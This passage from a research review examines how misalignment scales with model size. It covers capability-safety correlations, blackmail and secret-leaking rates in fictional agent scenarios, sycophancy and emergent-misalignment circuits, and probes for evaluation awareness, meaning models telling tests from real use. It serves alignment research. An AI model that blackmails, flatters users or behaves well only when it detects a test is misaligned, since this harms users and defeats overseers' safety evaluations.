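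The first step held up well within families, where the main capability measure was nearly linear in log compute (R² above 0.9). Using the second step, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

If capability is linear in log compute within a family, as in the first equation, and log compute is linear in log parameters, all three measures give almost the same graph. A capability score is therefore mainly useful for comparing families. Those comparisons rely on the second equation, where α and β have no subscript f and so are the same for every family. Applied to misalignment, this would mean that two equally capable models from different developers should be about equally misaligned, even if one developer did far more safety training.

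Later in 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues used a capability score to examine safety benchmarks. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, is named for the practice of presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark's scores to mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is the sum of its results, weighted this way, and this score captured 71% of the variation.

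The scores show why parameter counts travel badly between families. Falcon 40B scored 0.54, below Llama-3 8B at 1.10, although it has five times as many parameters. Ren and colleagues then calculated rank correlations between each safety benchmark and both capability and training compute, scoring every benchmark so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
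|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | does not echo the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Larger and more capable models knew more about ethics and were also more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest distinguishing tests of what a model knows from tests of how it tends to behave, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. Using compute instead of capability as the measure of scale hardly changes the results on three of the four benchmarks. The results do change on MACHIAVELLI, but the team had compute figures for only 21 of the 26 models, so part of the difference may come from the five missing models.

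These correlations also matter for fine-tuning experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein used TruthfulQA as a second measure of emergent misalignment. Because TruthfulQA scores closely follow general ability, a model that fine-tuning has made less capable can lose points without becoming less honest. Comparing it with a copy trained on secure code removes this problem only if both kinds of training reduce ability equally.

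### Later tests of capability and safety

Newer studies have mostly measured behaviour in agents, and they find a weaker and less stable relationship. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the least safe.

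*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct follow-up to *Safetywashing*. It compared how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios with their combined score on two knowledge tests. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the rank correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −0.44, meaning that more capable models tended to behave worse. The correlation was 0.07 among 19 models added later and −0.16 across all 40. These estimates are uncertain enough that the true correlation may not have changed.

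Wang's team also tested something close to the assumption in Ruan's second equation. Models with similar capability scores differed substantially in safety depending on who had made them. Across each developer's models, the correlation between capability and avoiding misaligned acts was positive for some developers and negative for others, with an average of −0.14. These results don't support a common trend, though the comparisons don't isolate the effect of size because each developer's models span several generations.

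Their results for AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, include several small comparisons within families. As model size increased, the safety score fell in Llama 3.1 (0.89 at 8B, 0.78 at 70B), rose in GPT-4.1 (0.42 for nano, 0.51 for mini and 0.60 for the full model) and hardly changed in Amazon's Nova (0.76 and 0.75). Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same number of parameters as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, scored 0.39. The newer post-training therefore lowered the score by more than three times as much as going from 8B to 70B did. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the 8B model's score may overstate its safety.

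Early in the project, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two of their benchmarks over seven models, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude. Qwen2.5 has only seven sizes, and most families have fewer, so a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 across one family is weak evidence unless repeated runs show the same pattern.

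*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about applying human rights to people's actual circumstances, again finds little connection between capability and safety among current models. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points and lowered the safety score by 0.09. Going from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised capability by 0.61 and safety by 0.11. Researchers can compare closed models within a product line by capability even though their sizes are secret.

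### What else changes within a family

Open families have hidden differences too. The most important for misalignment research is probably distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Alibaba gave Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B its full post-training, but trained the dense models from 0.6B to 14B mainly by distilling those two. Google used distillation for the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models but not for the 27B model, and used it for every size of Gemma 3. Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama models by cutting down the 8B model and training them partly on the outputs of the 8B and 70B models.

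A small model distilled from a large one may resemble it for that reason, so finding the same misalignment direction in both is weak evidence that a mechanism would arise independently at each size. When only some sizes are distilled, the change of training method can also look like an effect of scale. Both Chua's team and Domingues and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, which is distilled, with Qwen3-32B, which is not. Comparing the 8B and 14B models as well would help, since both are distilled.

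Small models sometimes copy larger ones even without formal distillation. The Qwen team used Qwen2-72B-Instruct to write synthetic training text for Qwen2.5, so Qwen2.5-0.5B probably learned partly from text written by a 72B assistant.

Parameter counts also include the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix, which turns vectors back into token probabilities. Qwen2.5 models up to 3B use one matrix for both jobs (tied embeddings), while those from 7B upwards use two. With a vocabulary of about 151,700 tokens, the shared matrix in the 0.5B model has 151,700 × 896 ≈ 136 million parameters, or 27% of the model. In the 32B model, the two matrices have about 1.55 billion, or 5%. Without these matrices, the 32B model is about 84 times the size of the 0.5B model instead of 64 times.

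The proportions of the rest of the network change unevenly. The Qwen2.5 models have 24, 28, 36, 28, 48, 64 and 80 layers, from smallest to largest. The 7B model is wider than the 3B model but has eight fewer layers. Its embeddings are untied, unlike the 3B model's, and its maximum context is 128,000 tokens rather than 32,000. A jump in misalignment between these two sizes could come from any of these changes. A jump between 14B and 32B would be easier to attribute to scale, because both models have untied embeddings and the same maximum context, and the larger one has more layers with more parameters in each.

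Two open projects control or document more of this. The Pythia models share the same training text and involve no distillation or post-training. They are well suited to questions about pretraining, but researchers can use them to study how safety training breaks down only if they add that training themselves. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with its training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and post-training recipe. Its sizes do not all train on the same amount of text (about 4, 5 and 6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 at 7B, 13B and 32B), but researchers can find out what each model learned from and repeat the post-training with changes. Both projects' models are far less capable than current frontier models.

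### Whether larger models fail more inconsistently

The studies above measure how often models behave badly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of larger models are more systematic. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal makes the same error every time, while a muddled one makes a different error on each attempt. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

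error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. A value of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and 1 means its failures cancel out on average. They usually collected 30 answers per question.

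Incoherence can rise as a model makes the same mistake less often. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question wrongly with probability p, always choosing the same wrong option. Under the Brier score (squared error on probabilities), one of the versions in the paper, the error is 2p, the squared bias is 2p² and the variance is 2p(1 − p). Incoherence is variance divided by error, so it equals 1 − p. A model that is wrong half the time scores 0.5, and one that is wrong a tenth of the time scores 0.9.

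To test the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues ran Qwen3 models of up to 32B parameters on MMLU, grouping questions by difficulty, measured by how long the 32B model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors also became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions and so made up the larger part of the remaining error.

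The length of a model's reasoning had a much clearer effect. In every model and task tested, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly identical incoherence at a given length of reasoning.

A synthetic experiment gave the strongest size trend. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function had four variables, and the training data came from 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. Each trained model then ran for 2,048 steps on its own predictions from 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the minimum, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that the models learned the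 correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that incoherence in Gemma 3 fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. He also argues that a small model in the synthetic experiment misses the target because it lacks ability, not because it has a different goal. His most general objection is to the incoherence ratio. A model with tiny bias and small variance counts as highly incoherent, but it might still pursue a harmful goal effectively.

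Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's senior researchers, replied that two of the three comparisons by intelligence showed a clear positive relationship between intelligence and incoherence. One was the synthetic experiment, and the other was a survey in which a few people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. Neither measured the errors of working language models. He argued that a deceptive model with a fixed hidden goal would show up as bias, and that trends measured in small systems predict superintelligent ones better than thought experiments do. He also agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy. The revised post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship as inconsistent.

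The result on reasoning length has drawn criticism too. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule out question difficulty by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the pattern still comes from the questions, because a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the pattern reveals little about the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single figure combines failures with different causes, which may need different remedies.

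The incoherence measure needs care when applied to emergent misalignment, because high variance across answers does not rule out a single stable mechanism. If 20% of a model's answers to a question are misaligned, the formula above gives an incoherence of 0.8, and if 50% are, it gives 0.5. A larger model that became misaligned more often would therefore look more systematic than a smaller one, even if the same internal direction produced the misaligned answers in both.

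## How to tell whether models of different size share a mechanism

It is not obvious what it means for the same internal direction to produce misaligned answers in two models of different size. A direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B is a list of 896 numbers, and one in Qwen2.5-32B is a list of 5,120. Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and is undefined if their lengths differ. Equal lengths don't solve the problem. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B both have residual streams of 5,120 numbers, but nothing in training makes the 700th number mean the same thing in both. Even if the two models shared a mechanism, their directions could look unrelated.

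Cosine similarity makes sense for comparing fine-tuned copies of one model because they start with the same coordinates. Even in such copies, Li and colleagues found low or negative similarity between misalignment directions from advice-style and code-style training data.

### Four standards

Researchers can mean at least four things when they say that two models share a mechanism. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

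| Standard | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Ask both models the same questions and score the answers in the same way | Low, and possible with closed models |
| Same information | Fit a linear probe in each model and compare accuracy at similar relative depths | Low, but requires access to activations |
| Same causal effect | Add or remove the corresponding direction in each model and measure the change in behaviour | Moderate, because each layer and strength needs new answers |
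| Same circuit | Find the components that produce the behaviour and check that corresponding ones carry out the same steps | High, and rises with model size |

Models that misbehave equally often may do so for different reasons, and a mechanism can survive after the behaviour has mostly gone. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one. In the older model, 57 of the 72 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in sycophancy were also among the 72 most involved in separating true from false statements. This overlap fell only slightly, to 51 heads, in the newer model.

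A probe can succeed in both models simply because any competent model will probably represent what the prompt mentions, such as a test. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists probing as a method that takes little compute but gives no causal guarantees.

Steering and ablation provide causal evidence, but the same direction can affect behaviour through different mechanisms in different models. For example, steering with a direction for hostile language might increase misaligned answers even in a small model that has no toxic persona. In a large model, ablating a direction that normally contributes to misalignment can leave behaviour unchanged because other components take over.

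A circuit is a set of components, usually attention heads and MLP blocks (which process each token separately), that together produce a behaviour. Similar circuits in models of different sizes don't prove that the models share a mechanism. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits made of whole heads and blocks are often not specific to a task. They tested five models of 2B to 4B parameters on six tasks. With one standard method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits of different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.23. A sweep therefore needs to include circuits for unrelated tasks as a control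 and use the same discovery method at every size.

Comparing mechanisms across model sizes requires a definition of "corresponding components", because attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five kinds of correspondence: what components do, when they appear in training, where they are, how they interact with other components, and what geometric structure they have. Trott tested two of these, timing in training and position, on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs of each Pythia model from 14M to 410M. The heads typically appeared after about 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied much more than their timing, especially between sizes.

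### Learned maps between models

Researchers can get around the difference in dimension by learning a translation. They run the same text through both models and record the small model's vector h_S and the large model's vector h_L at the same tokens. They then choose a matrix A and an offset p to minimise

Σ ‖A h_S + p − h_L‖² + λ‖A‖²

The last term discourages large weights. For Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32B, A has 5,120 rows and 896 columns, or about 4.6 million numbers. A direction v from the small model becomes Av, which has 5,120 entries and can be compared with a direction found in the large model. The offset p drops out because a direction is a difference between two vectors: (A h₁ + p) − (A h₂ + p) = A(h₁ − h₂). *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) was an early proposal to steer large models this way, but it keeps the offset and uses Av + p.

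A stronger test is to steer the large model with the translated direction. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map to the vectors each model uses to turn its final state into token probabilities. Steering vectors translated from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B model mostly had similar effects there. *VERS* (2026) translates a direction from Qwen3-1.7B that reduces expressions of doubt during reasoning. The translated direction shortened the reasoning and reduced doubt at every size tested, up to 235B.

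*VERS* was less successful at reading the larger models through such a map. It also used a tool, trained on the 1.7B model, that describes activations in words and rebuilds them from the description. The rebuilt activations retained 63% of the original variance in the 1.7B model, but only 33–39% in the 8B and 30B models. A single direction can therefore transfer between models even when much of the other information in the activations does not.

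Maps from small to large models can also miss mechanisms in the large model. Since A has only 896 columns, every translated direction lies in a space of at most 896 dimensions, or 17.5% of the 5,120 in the 32B model. Translating directions from the small model cannot find a mechanism outside that space, such as one that only the large model has learned.

How well a map between models works also depends on the layer. In *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), low-compute linear maps between Qwen and Llama models worked only near the top of the network. Moving one block further down lowered the score from 70 to 67 when mapping one way and from 58 to 0 the other way. Maps within one family may work further from the top, since the *VERS* direction worked about equally well at layers 22 to 30 of Qwen3-8B, though it was too weak at layer 18.

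In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) translated circuits instead of directions. They scored the importance of each component in a small model and trained a matrix to predict importance scores in a larger one. To test a prediction, they left the larger model's highest-scoring components unchanged and replaced the other components' activations with those from an altered prompt. The scores in this table are the performance that remained on multiple-choice questions, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The last column shows how far the transferred circuit closed the gap between a random map and direct analysis of the larger model.

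| Models | Random map | Transferred circuit | Direct analysis | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

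Shao and colleagues report higher recovery, such as 50% for Llama 1B to 8B and 28–33% for Qwen2.5, because they divide the transferred score by the direct score without subtracting the random score. The strong result for Llama 1B to 3B is also partly due to a weak reference, since direct analysis of the 3B model scored only 0.47.

Matching layers by relative depth alone, without any training, scored 0.25 on all six tasks, the same as a random map. Relative depth can suggest which layers to examine, but it does not identify corresponding components.

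### Testing for equivalence without explaining the model

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. Changing a component that has no effect on a task leaves the model solving the task in the same way, so researchers can make many variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task. If two models use the same algorithm, model 2 should be at least as similar to model 1 as model 1's variants are.

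The test repeats the following steps n times:

1. Make two variants of model 1 and two of model 2.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn the activations of one variant into those of another, in both directions.
3. Add one point if the first variant of model 1 is at least as close to the other variant of model 1 as to a variant of model 2.
4. Make the same comparison starting from model 2, and add another point if it holds.

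If s is the total number of points, the score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

When the two models are indistinguishable, each comparison succeeds about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. When variants are always closest to their own model, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva built transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high for networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting.

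Sun and Toneva then measured congruity among GPT-2 and Pythia models of 85M to 2.9B parameters on a task called indirect object identification. The prompt mentions John and Mary and ends with "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. They conclude that researchers could interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B.

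The method reduces the work by less than this suggests, because to make the variants, researchers must already know which components lie outside the circuit in both models, and finding those takes a lot of work in a large one. The method's theory also shows that similar activations are weak evidence of a shared mechanism when the proposed explanation is so abstract that many different networks would fit it. "The model adopts a toxic persona" is probably that kind of explanation. Learned maps have a similar problem. Sun and Toneva cite work by Sutter and colleagues showing that, under mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any circuit to any explanation, so maps need to be simple and tested on new data.

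### Circuits for ordinary tasks

The best evidence that circuits persist across sizes comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They traced circuits in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters on four simple tasks. One was indirect object identification, in which a sentence mentions two people, repeats one name, and must be completed with the other. In the models that learned this task, the circuit works in three steps. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the other name or suppresses the repeated one in the answer.

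Individual heads changed function during training, but the three steps remained. One head in Pythia-160M, for example, stopped copying names partway through. The heads in the last step accounted for more than 70% of the measured effect on the answer. Larger models used the same steps with small differences, such as duplicate-token heads, which the 160M circuit lacked. A test that required identical heads would have missed this similarity. Larger models also used more components, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, and they left the 6.9B and 12B models out of the circuit search because of the compute required.

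Much larger models are harder to compare with small ones because the small ones may lack the ability being studied. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Google DeepMind's 70B Chinchilla model chooses the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. It was right 68% of the time, while the 1B and 7B models scored 25% and 26%, about chance. The team found 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks responsible for 80% of the positive direct effect on the answer. They explained some of these heads as selecting the nth item in a list, but this explanation held only partly when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. Existing tools could locate important components at 70B but did not fully explain them, and the 7B model had no circuit to compare them with.

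### Attention design as a confound

The size of a model's circuits may depend on both its parameter count and how its attention works. For each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with keys from that token and earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more of its token's value the head copies. Pythia uses multi-head attention, in which every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but four key-value heads, so seven query heads share each key-value head.

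*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three models from each family on three tasks: identifying the indirect object, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling facts. The table gives the number of attention heads Venkatesh had to remove, one at a time, to cause 80% damage.

| Model | Indirect object | Repeated sequence | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 (task not learned) | 135 |
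| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

A model's family predicts these numbers much better than its size does. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Separating these causes would require matched models trained with each kind of attention.

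The counts are also not quite comparable. Removing one key-value head in Qwen2.5-7B disrupts seven query heads, so six removals could affect up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 removed from Pythia-6.9B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first attention layer. Removing a head there could disrupt almost anything the model does later, so these may be general-purpose components of the kind Li and Subramani describe. Venkatesh's control, which removes a random head from a middle layer, does not rule this out.

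Within Qwen2.5, the location changed abruptly. The top head for names was in the last layer at 0.5B and in the first at 1.5B and 7B, and the top head for facts moved from the fifth layer to the first. The 0.5B model needed eight removals on facts according to the text, but one according to the results table. Researchers who checked only the same relative depth at each size would have missed these moves. The number of query heads per key-value head is six at 1.5B and seven at the other two sizes, so researchers should report it alongside parameter count.

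### Circuits for misaligned behaviour

Pandey's study of sycophancy and lying comes closest to comparing circuits across model sizes for a misaligned behaviour. In each of 12 models, Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output changed when a user stated a false belief instead of a true one, and again when the model read a false statement instead of a true one. The top groups from the two rankings shared 13 of 15 heads in Gemma 2 at 2B, 16 of 26 at 9B and 26 of 39 at 27B. In Qwen2.5, they shared 11 of 19 at 1.5B, 30 of 51 at 32B and 48 of 72 at 72B. Chance would produce about one shared head in each case.

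Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to help the model resist a user's false belief. But each overlap is between two behaviours in one model, and Pandey did not match heads in the 2B model to heads in the 27B model. The results therefore show that each model has a similar kind of structure, but do not establish that they have the same circuit.

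Tests that work on small models can become uninformative or impractical on larger ones. Replacing the shared heads' output with its average was informative in models up to 7B but not at 70B, where Pandey suspects that other components compensate. From 32B upwards, testing heads individually took too much compute, so Pandey tested them as a group. *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a study of alignment-related circuits, reports a similar pattern in four pairs of small and large models from the same generation. In each pair, the strongest effect of intervening on a single head was smaller in the larger model, but swapping activations between prompts remained informative up to 72B. A team that used only single-head tests could wrongly conclude that a mechanism disappears as models grow.

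*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) provides the most direct circuit evidence for emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir made three model organisms by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice. For each organism, they computed a misalignment direction from the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They then inserted the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the residual stream towards that direction at layer 23. The same three heads ranked among the top five of 368 in all three organisms.

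To test whether the heads matter, the team replaced the outputs of each organism's top five with those of the original model while it wrote answers:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall. The team also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one organism to another and measured the preference for prewritten misaligned answers over aligned ones. On average, the transplants reproduced 59% to 119% of the effect of the organism's own heads.

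So the three organisms share part of a circuit. Inserting the top five heads into the original model produced only about 22% of the full shift towards the misalignment direction for medical advice, and about half for the other two. The replacement test used nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and all the prewritten answers came from the medical organism. All three datasets consist of harmful advice, so the heads may matter less after training on insecure code.

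Most importantly for a sweep, Haseeb and Tahir compared datasets at one model size. All three organisms began as copies of the same model, so each head number refers to the same component in all of them. The 3B model has 36 layers with 16 heads each, while the 7B model has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so the shared heads have no obvious counterparts in the 7B model. Repeating the experiment at 7B and 14B would show whether a few heads again account for much of the effect. Researchers could then compare what those heads respond to and use a learned map to test whether they correspond across sizes.

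### Which standards have been met

Pythia meets all four standards on indirect object identification, but only up to 2.8B. For larger models, the evidence on ordinary behaviour is mostly limited to causal effects, such as the direction for doubt that works in Qwen3 from 1.7B to 235B. Circuits transferred well between one pair of small Llama models but poorly in Qwen2.5, which many misalignment researchers use.

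For emergent misalignment, models of several sizes meet the behavioural standard when trained on harmful advice, though their rates of misalignment differ. Probe and steering experiments can test the standards for information and causal effect. The evidence does not meet the circuit standard, because the shared heads were found in a single 3B model. The evidence for sycophancy is somewhat stronger, with a similar internal structure from 1.5B to 72B, but nobody has yet matched its components across sizes.

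## Probe studies: evaluation awareness and deception by model size

Several teams have run the same linear probe on models of many sizes. They have most often studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a safety test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. Two studies applied nearly the same probe to open model families and reached opposite conclusions about how evaluation awareness changes with model size.

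### How the probe works

The method comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which used it on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It has six steps:

1. Take 203 pairs of short prompts. In the published example, both prompts ask whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation and offer the choices (A) Yes and (B) No. One ends with the answer A and the other with B.
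2. Run every prompt through the model and record the residual stream at the answer letter, at every layer.
3. At each layer, subtract the mean vector for the "deployment" answers from the mean for the "evaluation" answers, and scale the result to length one. This is the probe direction v.
4. Take 400 new prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half typical of tests and half typical of real use. Project the vector h of each token onto v and average over the T tokens of the prompt, giving a score s = (1/T) Σ v·h.
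5. At each layer, calculate the AUROC, which is the chance that a random prompt of one kind scores above a random prompt of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5.
6. Keep the layer with the best result.

Nguyen and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23 of 80. On the same prompts, a random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so a probe has to score well above 0.6 to suggest that it detects more than formatting.

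### Two conclusions about size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported results for 15 models from 0.27B to 70B. They measured each model's distance from guessing and concluded that it follows a power law in model size N:

|AUROC − 0.5| = a · Nᵇ, with b above zero

They proposed using this law to forecast the behaviour of larger models. Their main analysis covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS, and leaves out Qwen2.5.

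*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) covers six sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Gemma 2, with two Llama 3.2 models for contrast. Manek also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test or real use.

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
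| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

Manek concludes that evaluation awareness does not grow smoothly with model size, since it goes up and down in Qwen2.5 and falls in Gemma 2. Manek also concludes that the layer where it is easiest to detect moves from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones.

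### Which differences exceed noise

The table has no error bars, but the number of test prompts is enough to estimate them. For an AUROC of A with n prompts in each class, a standard approximation is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / n²

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). With A = 0.75 and n = 200, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625, so

SE² = [0.1875 + 199 × 0.0375 + 199 × 0.0804] / 40,000 = 0.00059

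and the standard error is about 0.024. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.034, so it needs to exceed roughly 0.067 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Only four of the 15 pairs of Qwen2.5 sizes differ by that much: the 0.5B and 7B models each score below the 1.5B and 3B models. After correction for the 15 comparisons, only the drop at 7B is still close to significant. The partial recovery at 14B (0.064 above the 7B model) is within noise, as are all the differences between 14B, 32B and the best small models.

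The evidence for a decline is stronger in Gemma 2. The 27B model scores 0.170 below the 2B model, far more than chance would explain, and the drop of 0.096 from 2B to 9B is also significant. The drop of 0.074 from 9B to 27B is just short of significance, because the standard error grows as the AUROC approaches 0.5.

These thresholds are approximate. All the models were tested on the same 400 prompts, so their errors probably overlap, and a paired test could detect smaller differences. But the calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts, and a different set of contrastive pairs might move the scores by more.

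Reporting only each model's best layer also inflates its score. A useless probe scores 0.5 on average, with a standard error of 0.029. If Gemma 2 27B's 46 layers gave 46 independent useless probes, the best would reach 0.588 about one time in 20. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true 5% threshold is lower, but the model's score of 0.586 is still little evidence of awareness. Counting special characters scored slightly higher in Nguyen's test. Choosing the layer on one half of the prompts and scoring it on the other half would remove the bias from picking the best layer.

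### Whether a power law holds

Most of the families in Chaudhary's study have too few model sizes to show a power law. The paper names ten models (five Gemma 3, two Llama 3.1, two Phi-3 and one GPT-OSS), so the total of 15 presumably includes the Qwen models left out of the main analysis. The evidence for the power law is a smoothed trend line through the pooled points, without an exponent or a measure of fit. As with the pooled correlation for emergent misalignment, differences between families could produce much of the slope.

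The single GPT-OSS data point also depends on the chat template, the markup that separates the user's words from the model's. Chaudhary and colleagues tested three templates, and the default gave a much higher AUROC than the other two.

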